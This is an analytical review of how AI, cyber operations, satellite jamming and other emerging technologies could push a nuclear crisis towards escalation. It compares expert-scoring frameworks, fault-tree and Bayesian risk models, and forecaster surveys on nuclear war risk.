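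### Weapons, jamming and close approaches in orbit

Satellites were vulnerable long before private companies launched thousands of them. Since 2007, China, the United States, India and Russia have each used a missile to destroy one of their own satellites in low orbit. The most important satellites for nuclear warning and communication are mostly in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A missile would take hours to reach them, so their owner might have time to notice and respond.

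Dedicated anti-satellite weapons may threaten these high satellites much more than missile defences that can also hit satellites do. Acton and colleagues therefore suggested that Russia and the United States consider a ban on testing and deploying dedicated weapons. A ban would still leave many low satellites exposed, but it could protect those whose loss would be most likely to cause a nuclear crisis.

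Jamming means drowning out a satellite's signal with a stronger one. It leaves no debris and usually does no lasting harm, so it may help a commander avoid more violent measures. The effect on the victim depends on what the satellite was sending and when. Losing a link for ten minutes might be a nuisance on an ordinary day, but it could be very serious if the link carried missile warnings and the president had only seven minutes to decide. Engineers may also need time to tell jamming from a fault.

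Satellites can also manoeuvre close to one another. An approaching satellite might be there to inspect, refuel or repair, or it might be a weapon moving into range. The other satellite's owner faces much the same uncertainty as a government that finds foreign code in its network. The advantage in orbit is that several countries can track objects there, so governments could announce approaches in advance or agree on minimum distances, and others could check whether they complied.

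Protecting satellites can create nuclear risks. Russia uses its early-warning radars to track objects in space as well as incoming missiles. Acton and colleagues point out that in a war, the United States might attack those radars to stop them from helping Russia target American satellites, which would also deprive Russia of part of its defence against surprise attack. Recent wars have included attacks on warning radars and satellite networks.

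Constellations of many small satellites, the remedy several analysts favour, help only if those satellites can do the same job as the large ones. For example, a thousand communications satellites can't detect a missile launch if none of them carries the right sensor.

### Hurried, overloaded and deceived leaders

Leaders have to interpret attacks and false alarms, often within minutes. Johnson uses Barry Posen's account of inadvertent escalation to examine how AI might affect their interpretations.

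Posen gave three causes of such escalation, and Johnson expects AI to aggravate all of them. The first is the "security dilemma", in which a state's efforts to protect itself can make others feel less safe. For example, if a state uses AI to improve its conventional missiles, its rival might suspect preparations for a disarming strike. The second is the "fog of war", or confusion about what is happening, which gets worse when leaders receive more information than they can check. The third is military doctrine that favours early attacks on the enemy's command systems, and AI provides new ways to carry them out.

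Deception could add to the confusion. Another state or a terrorist group might spread false reports of a nuclear explosion, or of missiles leaving their bases, to push two rivals towards war. Johnson cites the false stories and doctored images that spread in India after a 2019 terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir. They inflamed public anger and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan. But a leader may be better informed than the public, and Johnson acknowledges that nobody has tested how such deception would work in a nuclear crisis. Johnson worries most about populist leaders who trust social media more than their own intelligence services.

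Heated public language doesn't always make war more likely. As Johnson notes, it can rally support at home and persuade an opponent that a government is serious. It also makes retreat more humiliating if the opponent doesn't give way.

Accurate information can be dangerous too. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that today's AI could help to cause a nuclear war even with people nominally in charge, by aggravating the ordinary weaknesses of human judgement. One of these is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

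Slovic and Lin illustrate this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. The participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner and without further American military deaths. Of those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those told that it would kill 2 million.

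When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. But 40 per cent chose one of the two nuclear options, mostly the smaller, because 100,000 deaths seemed relatively moderate by comparison.

The experiment didn't involve AI, and ordinary citizens may not choose as a president with advisers would. But it is relevant to decision-support software, which could influence a leader's choice through the military options it lists, even if every casualty estimate is correct. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information can't by itself ensure that leaders give enough weight to the suffering that the numbers represent.

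A language model misled the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, traces the error to an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other.

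Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the intelligence. CNN relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war".

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, went further and wrote that the mistake could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons. People also caught the error, although only after the operation had begun. The incident fits Kunertova's (2026) view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

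AI could also help overloaded leaders by sorting reports and pointing out contradictions. But Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using it safely in nuclear decisions. Software trained on years of routine exercises might misjudge a real mobilisation, when its users would be most inclined to rely on it.

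### How the mechanisms could combine

A conflict between the United States and China could involve most of these problems at once. Johnson points to America's preference for attacking command systems, China's mixture of nuclear and conventional missile forces, and the readiness of both countries to use cyber weapons early. A crisis over Taiwan might, for example, go like this:

| What happens | The purpose | What the other side may fear |
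|---|---|---|
| American hackers enter a Chinese military network | To learn about conventional missiles | They could block orders to China's nuclear forces |
| China sends mobile missiles out of their bases | To protect them from attack | China is preparing to launch |
| The United States uses more satellites, drones and AI to follow the missiles | To avoid being surprised | The United States is preparing a disarming strike |
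| China disables an American warning satellite | To help its conventional missiles get through | A nuclear attack is about to begin |

Nothing in this sequence has malfunctioned, and neither government wants a nuclear war. The American software's missile detections may all be accurate. Slovic and Lin use a similar example, in which AI correctly reports that mobile launchers are moving and the danger comes from how a worried official interprets the report.

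The steps also affect one another. China moves its missiles partly because it has found the intruders, and the movement gives the United States a reason to watch more closely. Better tracking then gives China a stronger reason to keep the missiles moving. Adding up the cyber, tracking and satellite risks as if they were separate would leave out these interactions.

Either government could still stop. The United States could tell China which of its operations were conventional, although China might not believe it. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Acton and colleagues report that almost all Chinese analysts trust that promise, while foreign experts are more sceptical. American leaders could also wait for the ground radars to confirm an attack, knowing that their submarines would probably survive one. China's leaders would find it harder to wait if they thought the intruders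 could block a launch order. Their engineers could send test messages, but a successful test wouldn't prove that a real order would get through.

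## Frameworks built from expert judgement

In a crisis like the one over Taiwan, several technologies could make matters worse at the same time. A government with limited money and staff has to decide which to deal with first, and it has no record of nuclear wars to consult. Some researchers have therefore used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements, often as scores.

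*Weapons of Mass Distortion* (Favaro, 2021) reports a King's College London survey of 61 experts on ten technologies. The scenario was a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state within the next ten years. The experts judged how far each technology might push such a crisis towards nuclear use once it had begun, but not whether the technology might start one.

### Scoring ten technologies

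The survey used the Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Methodology (STREAM). Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in 2013 for transport planners. Experts score how much a technology would affect some function, then how hard it would be to adopt in a particular place. Favaro knew of no earlier use of the method in nuclear policy.

A pilot study in 2020 had produced a list of 21 technologies. Favaro cut this to ten using Acton's list of non-nuclear threats to crisis stability: precise conventional weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, missile interceptors and tools for gathering information. Favaro added "wormhole escalation" to Acton's list. This is Rebecca Hersman's idea that a conflict might jump from a low level to a nuclear one instead of climbing step by step. A group of specialists then criticised the design at a 90-minute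 workshop.

The study starts from a list of dangers, so it is open to part of Roberts's complaint that authors assume the harm they set out to find, although the experts could still score a technology as stabilising. Other critics objected that many "emerging" technologies are old. Favaro (2021) conceded in a later summary, *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, that the term describes a community of experts and its literature better than it describes any fixed set of technologies, but kept the term because officials use it.

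Favaro found the experts through personal contacts and colleagues. By their own description, 58 per cent came from policy and the rest from science and technology. They could skip any technology they didn't know well, and each scored an average of 3.8 of the ten technologies. That makes about 230 sets of scores, or an average of roughly 23 per technology.

Each set contained answers to fourteen questions, eight of them about impact. The experts judged whether the technology could help deliver a disarming first strike, and answered three follow-up questions about the consequences. They also judged whether it would strengthen or weaken nuclear command and control, give leaders more or less time and awareness, spread false information, and face effective defences. The other six were about feasibility: how advanced the technology was in Britain, and how far money, training, regulation, law and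 ethics, and technical problems would hold it back.

Favaro put the answers on a common scale and reversed the scoring of some, so that a higher score always meant greater danger in a crisis or fewer obstacles to adoption. The averages were as follows.

| Group | Technology | Impact | Feasibility for the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Distort | Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 |
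| Compress | Anti-satellite missiles | 3.84 | 2.68 |
| Compress | Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| Compress | AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 |
| Compress | Close approaches in orbit | 3.58 | 3.29 |
| Compress | Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Thwart | Directed-energy weapons | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Illuminate | AI for surveillance | 2.75 | 3.74 |
| Illuminate | Small surveillance satellites | 2.44 | 4.29 |

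Technologies that "distort" corrupt the information leaders rely on. Spoofing, for instance, sends false signals to a satellite receiver. Technologies that "compress" speed up a conflict and leave less time for decisions. Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, might "thwart" a nuclear attack by destroying missiles in flight. The last two technologies "illuminate" a crisis by giving leaders better information.

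### How the machine learning worked

Favaro first plotted the averages on a chart and grouped the technologies by eye, then checked the result with a machine-learning method called k-means clustering. It treats each technology as a point whose coordinates are its scores. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program picks k starting centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make the following total as small as possible:

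total = the sum, over all technologies, of (distance from the technology to the centre of its group)²

More groups will always allow a smaller total, so the analyst stops when one more hardly helps. Favaro stopped at four.

Measured by the two averages in the table, jamming is 0.07 from deepfakes and 0.38 from hypersonic missiles. However, the program formed the groups from the answers to the separate questions, so technologies with closer averages do not always share a group. Directed-energy weapons and AI for surveillance are 0.34 apart but in different groups, while anti-satellite missiles and robot swarms are 0.84 apart but in the same group.

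K-means doesn't name its groups, so seven of the experts met online to work out what the members of each group had in common. Favaro calls the algorithm a "black box" whose grounds for grouping are unknowable. That seems too pessimistic, because anyone with the data could compare the groups' average answers question by question.

The last step was to test whether chance alone could easily explain the differences in scores. Every pair of technologies from different groups differed at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The weakest result was for deepfakes and close approaches in orbit, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 1.8 per cent of the time if experts rated the two alike. The combined scores of the four groups also differed.

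This check is weaker than it sounds because the program had already used the same scores to separate unlike technologies, so a test on those scores was likely to find differences. A more convincing test would form the groups from half of the experts' answers and see whether the other half produced the same ones. Different people also scored different technologies, so some of the differences may reflect who answered. Even a perfect result would show only that the experts saw these technologies differently, not that they were right about a future crisis.

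### Why distortion came first

Favaro concluded that jamming, spoofing and deepfakes were the most worrying group because they scored high on both impact and feasibility. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and some non-state groups can already jam and spoof satellite signals, and a phone app can produce a plausible deepfake in seconds. The experts thought these tools could confuse leaders, leave them less time to decide and weaken nuclear command systems. Leaders who had to assume that all their intelligence was compromised might strike blindly and possibly first.

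The ranking depends almost entirely on feasibility. The average impact score is 3.73 for technologies that distort and 3.61 for those that compress, or 3.71 without robot swarms. The feasibility scores differ much more, at 3.65 and 3.11 respectively.

But the experts were judging feasibility for Britain. They gave anti-satellite missiles the highest impact score and the lowest feasibility score, even though Russia and others have already tested such missiles. In a crisis with Russia, a British government would have more reason to worry about Russia's missiles than about the difficulty of building its own. Favaro acknowledges that the study did not assess what adversaries could do or what countermeasures might appear.

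The impact average also has a problem, because it excludes the three follow-up questions. Favaro reasonably left them out because they overlapped with the main question about a first strike, but one was about how likely the technology's use was to provoke a nuclear response, perhaps the survey's most direct question about nuclear risk. The experts thought hypersonic missiles were the most likely of the ten technologies to enable a disarming strike or provoke a nuclear response, and expected them to cut decision time the most. Their impact average is still slightly lower than that of jamming. An official who cared most about a first strike could reasonably rank hypersonic missiles first, and Favaro preferred groups to a single ranking partly so that officials could choose their own weights.

 

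The low scores for surveillance reflect the watching country's point of view, since its leaders gain time and awareness. An opponent whose mobile launchers appeared in the images might give the same satellites much higher scores.

### Three axes and forty boxes

The physicist Christopher Chyba took a simpler approach, without a survey, in the essay *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020). The essay examines technologies along three axes: how fast they are advancing and spreading, what they mean for deterrence and defence, and how directly they could affect decisions in a crisis. Its examples include hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons, AI and constant overhead surveillance. The method produces an argument instead of a number, so readers can dispute each step, but two analysts using the same axes may well reach different answers.

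*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, presents a matrix of five technologies and eight military tasks. In a survey, 25 security experts from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa scored each technology's impact on stability from 1 to 5 for every task. The table gives the percentage who chose 4 or 5.

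| Task | Hypersonic missiles | Cyber | Directed energy | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 68 | 24 | 14 | 62 | 24 |
| Surprise attack | 56 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 19 |
| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 16 | 52 | 5 | 81 | 66 |
| Deceiving enemy surveillance | 4 | 52 | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| Disrupting communications | 24 | 81 | 38 | 85 | 42 |
| Delegating launch authority | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 42 |
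| Hiding weapons | 4 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 28 |
| Protecting weapons | 20 | 23 | 33 | 47 | 19 |

The matrix makes it harder to treat a technology as having a single effect. Most of the experts thought AI was important for disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis, but only about a quarter thought it was important for a first strike. Ellison and colleagues suggest that experts see AI and cyber operations mainly as aids to a physical attack. No technology got a high score from even half of the experts for any of the three defensive tasks.

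Small differences in the table mean little. The figures for hypersonic missiles all fit 25 respondents, while the others fit 21, so four people probably skipped most of the survey. If so, the gap between space (85 per cent) and cyber (81 per cent) for disrupting communications is a difference of one respondent.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a technology is harmful. The experts rated only the size of each technology's impact on stability, and a satellite that helps to protect a retaliatory force could have a large beneficial impact. Favaro's scale, by contrast, separated harmful effects from helpful ones.

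### Satellite jamming in the three schemes

Favaro's experts scored jamming and spoofing together as one technology. It ranked second of the ten technologies for impact and third for feasibility, which put it in the most worrying group.

Applying Chyba's axes to jamming gives a more mixed result. The basic technique is decades old, but it has spread widely, and newer equipment can jam more frequencies. Its effect on deterrence is probably limited, since jamming doesn't destroy missiles or submarines and stops when the jammer is switched off. Its effect on decisions in a crisis could be large if the jammed signal carried missile warnings or launch orders. An analyst using these axes might therefore worry more about the jamming of a few links at particular moments than about jamming in general.

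The Hague matrix has no separate column for jamming. It could belong under space, because the target is a satellite link, or under cyber, where Ellison and colleagues discuss "digital jamming" and spoofing. The choice hardly matters for disrupting communications, but it matters a great deal for a first strike, because 62 per cent gave space a high score there and only 24 per cent gave cyber one.

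| Scheme | Where jamming fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favaro | Its own category, with spoofing | Among the most worrying technologies |
| Chyba | Judged on three axes | Widespread, with a limited effect on retaliation but possibly a large one on crisis decisions |
| Ellison and colleagues | Under space or cyber | Important for disrupting communications; for a first strike, the answer depends on the column |

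The space column also covers anti-satellite missiles and swarms of surveillance satellites. In Favaro's survey, anti-satellite missiles had the highest impact score and small surveillance satellites the lowest, so an expert's score for "space" must depend heavily on which one the expert had in mind.

Neither survey distinguished between satellite links, so they grouped jamming a missile-warning satellite with the satellite navigation interference that made a British survey drone crash into a house in December 2019. Favaro supports the familiar remedy of adding satellites, but notes that each one also gives an attacker something else to exploit.

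### What a government can learn from the scores

The surveys are most useful where experts agree. Two panels, answering different questions four years apart, both considered interference with satellite signals or communications a serious problem. That is a good reason for a government to check which of its warnings and orders depend on a single satellite, and what the backup is. Both panels could still have made the same mistake, since their members probably read much of the same literature. Favaro warns that even specialists can be swayed by hype.

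Averages can also hide disagreement. An average of 3 might mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. The Hague percentages at least show what share of experts gave a high score.

None of these figures is a probability, because nobody asked the experts to estimate one. Jamming's impact score of 3.75 is compatible with a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear use in a crisis or a 1 in 100,000 chance. A score of 4 also does not mean twice the danger of a score of 2.

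The experts also did not score combinations of the ten technologies, which make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. For example, a fake video might appear to show a general ordering an attack while jamming cuts the link that officials would use to check it. Either problem might be manageable alone. Favaro expects the most disruptive effects to come from combinations and singles out false information arriving when leaders have little time.

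### Tools meant for governments

Bianco and Paul (2024) wrote *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* for the European Leadership Network, a group of more than 450 European leaders. They used a series of expert workshops to develop a self-assessment for nuclear-armed states, covering AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies. Officials are meant to consider the six together, identify risks to their own command systems and choose "guardrails" to reduce them.

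Bianco and Paul sort the risks into three levels. Technological risks come from the equipment, such as malfunctions and vulnerability to cyberattack. Operational risks come from the people using it, who may lack training or be unable to tell a real threat from a fake one. Strategic risks involve damage to relations between states, such as a loss of trust. A problem can move from one level to the next. For example, if hackers corrupt a warning program, its operators might believe a false alarm, and their government might then prepare its forces and frighten a rival.

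One entry on the list covers both automation bias, where operators may accept a program's output without checking it, and the opposite mistake, where they may reject a correct warning because they can't see how the program reached it. A government that trains its officers only to be sceptical could fix the first problem and worsen the second.

Bianco and Paul say the combined effects of the technologies exceed the sum of the separate ones. This is plausible, but they assume it at the outset of their framework and do not measure it. Six technologies can form 57 combinations of two or more, so officials would still have to decide which to examine.

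The choice of technologies is also open to dispute. Bianco, Paul and their partners selected the six from patents and other literature, looking for novelty, growth and possible military uses. They excluded hypersonic missiles because ordinary ballistic missiles already reach hypersonic speeds and the extra benefits of the new ones are debatable. Yet hypersonic missiles received the highest score for a first strike in the Hague survey. Both positions could be right if the missiles are dangerous but not much more dangerous than the ones states already have. A government assessing its total risk would need to include them, while one looking for new risks might not.

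Two other proposals from 2025 focus on AI. Alice Saltini proposed a framework for assessing its use in nuclear decisions, and the Federation of American Scientists called for American defence and nuclear agencies to write a standard risk assessment for AI in the nuclear command system. A narrower scope lets an assessor examine a particular program doing a particular job, which is useful because "AI" includes both a tool that schedules maintenance and one that interprets missile warnings.

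The European Leadership Network's next proposal was more ambitious. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) want nuclear-armed states to build "digital twins" of their decision-making systems. A digital twin is a computer model that updates as it receives data from the thing it represents. Engineers might use one to see how a machine would respond to a fault without damaging the machine.

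The proposed twin has five parts. The first takes in current intelligence and models possible crises, and the second tests whether the command system would withstand cyberattacks and false information. The third examines how bias and outside pressure might affect leaders' choices. The fourth lets officials practise responses and revise their policies, and the fifth safeguards against misuse. Users could also replay an episode such as the Cuban missile crisis and change one factor, such as the quality of the intelligence, to see whether the outcome changes.

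Between October 2024 and February 2025, the network and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute tested an early prototype with nuclear and technology specialists. The prototype covered only cyberattacks, AI and deepfakes. Pogrebna and colleagues concluded that modelling how a crisis escalates was among its most valuable uses, and that larger versions could help expose weaknesses in command systems. These judgements about usefulness don't establish that the prototype's crises unfolded as real ones would.

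That is hard to establish for any such model. Engineers can correct a twin of a machine by comparing it with the machine, but there have been very few nuclear crises to compare with a model. Pogrebna and colleagues themselves cite this shortage as a reason to distrust conventional risk analysis. A twin might represent the computers and radio links in a command system quite well, because engineers can test those, but its account of how a frightened president behaves would still depend on its designers' beliefs. Replays also need accurate history, but the proposal attributes the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to a misread radar, when the alarm came from satellites.

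A convincing but wrong model could be dangerous. Pogrebna and colleagues warn that a state might use a digital twin to plan for war, or to justify a pre-emptive attack by simulating an enemy under biased assumptions. Rivals might suspect a state of doing this even if it weren't. The twin would also hold secrets valuable enough to need as much protection as the command system itself. Running it offline might help, as the proposal suggests, but would be hard to reconcile with the continuous data flow that is supposed to distinguish a digital twin from an ordinary simulation.

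## Probability models and forecasts

Analysts usually estimate how likely a nuclear war is by dividing a route to nuclear use into steps, assigning each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Expert scores can't provide this estimate.

### Multiplying and adding

Take the route that begins with a false warning of attack. A simplified model has three terms:

yearly risk = f × q × r

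Here f is the number of serious false warnings a year, q is the chance that nobody identifies a given warning as false in time, and r is the chance that a leader facing an unresolved warning launches. The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | f | q | r | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| q triples | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.0012 |
| q triples and f halves | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
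| q triples and r doubles | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.0024 |

The starting risk is 1 in 2,500 a year. A cyberattack that slowed the people who check warnings might triple q, which would triple the risk. If better sensors then halved f, the risk would still be 1.5 times its starting level.

When two amplifiers are independent, their effects multiply. Tripling q and doubling r together raise the starting risk of 0.0004 sixfold, to 0.0024. Adding their separate effects, 0.0008 and 0.0004, to the starting risk would give only 0.0016. But changes to the terms may not be independent. If officers come to trust a sensor because it rarely gives false warnings, they may pass on the remaining ones with more conviction. If r doubled whenever f halved, the better sensor would not reduce the risk.

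A technology can instead add a term to the model by creating a new route to nuclear war. Suppose it allowed war to start without any warning of attack, with a yearly risk of 0.0002. The total yearly risk would be 0.0006, the same as in the table's third case, but the remedies would differ. A government that gave up launch on warning would bring r close to zero and remove nearly all of the amplified risk, but it would not reduce the risk from the new route.

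### A model of false alarms

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a much fuller model of a US-Russia war that starts with a false alarm. They call such a war inadvertent rather than accidental.

Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities when several events must all happen and adds them when any one would be enough. A technology that amplifies an existing risk changes a number on an existing branch, while one that creates a new route to disaster adds a branch. According to Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight have embraced this kind of analysis because it can estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, but applying it to deterrence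 is much harder.

The tree follows American warning procedure. When one type of sensor reports a possible attack, officers hold a "missile display conference". If a second type agrees, they hold a "threat assessment conference", and if the threat still looks convincing, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's procedure was roughly equivalent. In their model, three kinds of event could start the sequence:

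- a false alarm that two types of sensor seem to confirm
- during a crisis, a single-sensor alarm that officers can't resolve in time
- a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like an attack by the other country

The false-alarm figures came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when each year had between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues used a range of zero to 6 per cent for the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis. The most likely value, 2 per cent, corresponds to one Cuban Missile Crisis in fifty years.

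The model's estimates of whether a leader would launch rest on almost no evidence, so they mostly reflect ignorance. For a crisis, the model treats every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calmer times, it uses a single case from 1995, in which Russia's leaders considered a response to a false alarm and did not launch. The formula turns that case into an average launch probability of one in three.

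A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from all these ranges and calculated a yearly probability of war for each set.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

A yearly risk of 0.009 means about one war every 110 years. But the top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times its bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to the individual figures.

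The model has no term for AI, but its treatment of time shows where AI, cyber operations or faster missiles could matter. The chance that a single-sensor alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

q = e^(−w/y)

where w is the number of minutes available and y is the average number of minutes needed to resolve an alarm. The most likely value of y is 3.5. With 16 minutes available, the model's most likely figure for Russia facing land-based missiles in a crisis, q is about 1 per cent. Take away four minutes and it is about 3 per cent. If software halved the average checking time instead, q would fall about a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. The formula therefore gives optimists about automation as much support as pessimists, although Barrett and colleagues chose its shape for mathematical reasons and had little data with which to test it.

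Missiles from a nearby submarine leave almost no time, so q is close to 1. One of the most effective remedies in the model is therefore for both countries to credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would reduce the median risk from 0.009 to 0.003. Taking both countries' forces off alert half of the time would reduce it to 0.005.

Reducing false alarms helps less than one might expect. Nobody knows how often officers would wrongly pass a two-sensor alarm up to the president, so Barrett and colleagues inferred it from the number of past alarms that officers had stopped. If there had been two alarms a year for 37 years and officers had stopped all 74, the formula would give a 1 in 76 chance that the next one reached the president. With one alarm a year, officers would have stopped only 37, and the chance would be 1 in 39. The expected number of alarms reaching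 the president is about 0.026 a year in both cases.

This result is based on the record of past alarms, and improving a sensor would not erase that record. New warning software might make it less relevant, however, because officers who had correctly dismissed dozens of alarms from the old system would have no such history with its replacement.

### How much to believe an alarm

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains the hope that automated warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Bayes' theorem shows how much this would help a leader who has just received an alarm.

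Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days there would be about one real alarm and 100 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore about 1 per cent:

(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

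If better software made false alarms a hundred times rarer, one would occur about every 2,700 years. Such a system would be extremely reliable by ordinary standards, but a leader who launched in response to an alarm would still have only about a 50 per cent chance of responding to a real attack.

The starting probability matters as much as the equipment. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. A leader who only believed the chance had risen that far would be just as confident in the alarm, and 99.9 per cent sure with the improved software. But if the true chance were still one in a million, half of the alarms from the improved software would be false.

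Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that the American warning command gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a tense period, the intelligence already counted as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could supply the other. Officers also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis they would have treated such a failure as a sign of attack.

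Requiring two independent sensors to agree is a powerful safeguard against false alarms. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both would do so on the same day once in 100 million days. Even with the original one-in-a-million chance of attack, a double alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be real. But if one program interpreted both sensors, and a flaw made it report a false attack on both once in a million days, the likelihood that a double alarm was real would drop to about 49 per cent. A government that uses AI to merge its sensor data could therefore lose much of the protection it gets from having separate sensors, even if the program seldom makes mistakes.

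### A ceiling on launch risk

In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argued that human control was not enough, because a person can approve a launch on the basis of false information. They proposed that governments also agree to keep the probability of accidental launch below a set limit, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

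The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. This kind of rule specifies a result and leaves the method open. The commission illustrates it with a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by ripcord or automatic device. Saltini and Pan think such a rule would suit nuclear command because countries will use AI in different ways and the technology keeps changing.

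To test a system against the ceiling, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what could happen next. One of Saltini and Pan's examples starts with an AI program reporting a threat that doesn't exist. Backup systems might correct the report, or operators might check the original data. If neither happened, the error could end up in a recommendation to strike.

They give no figures, but hypothetical ones show how demanding the ceiling is. Suppose the program makes such an error once in ten years, the backup misses 1 in 100, the operators miss 1 in 100 of the errors that reach them, and the leader launches in one of every ten remaining cases. The yearly risk is then one in a million, ten times the ceiling. If the operators relaxed because the backup had raised no objection, and so missed half of the errors that reached them, the risk would be 500 times the ceiling.

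The proposed ceiling is also far below existing estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues' main median is 90,000 times higher, and the bottom of their lower range is 100 times higher. Governments might have to change much more than their use of AI to comply. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is easier to meet, since a country with an already dangerous system could meet it as long as AI did not add to the danger.

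Proving compliance would be harder still. A country would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below the ceiling. Reactor engineers can't wait that long either, but they can test pumps and valves and compare many similar plants. Saltini and Pan accept that their techniques are weak on human and organisational failures, and that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that a promise of human control doesn't guarantee safety. Rivals would also largely have to trust one another's calculations, since few governments would reveal how their command systems can fail.

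### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for probabilities directly, as Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) did in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

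| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Range of the middle half of answers | 1–18.5% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Nuclear detonation by 2030 after a government wrongly concludes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if five nuclear powers restrict AI in nuclear command | 0.8 times as high | 0.93 times as high |
| Risk of catastrophe with all six general policies in the survey | 0.5 times as high | 0.58 times as high |

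The third row uses Barrett and colleagues' definition of inadvertent war, so it can be roughly compared with their fault tree. Spread over the years to 2030, the experts' estimate is about 0.2 per cent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.02 per cent. The fault tree, which covered only two countries, gave a median of 0.9 per cent a year.

The row on AI comes closest to isolating that technology's contribution to the risk. Under the policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, and would suspend the use of high-risk models there. Seventy-eight per cent of the experts thought this would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and no expert or superforecaster thought it would increase it. The median expert's answer implies that the risk is 1.25 times as high without the policy as with it, and the median superforecaster's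 answer implies about 1.08 times.

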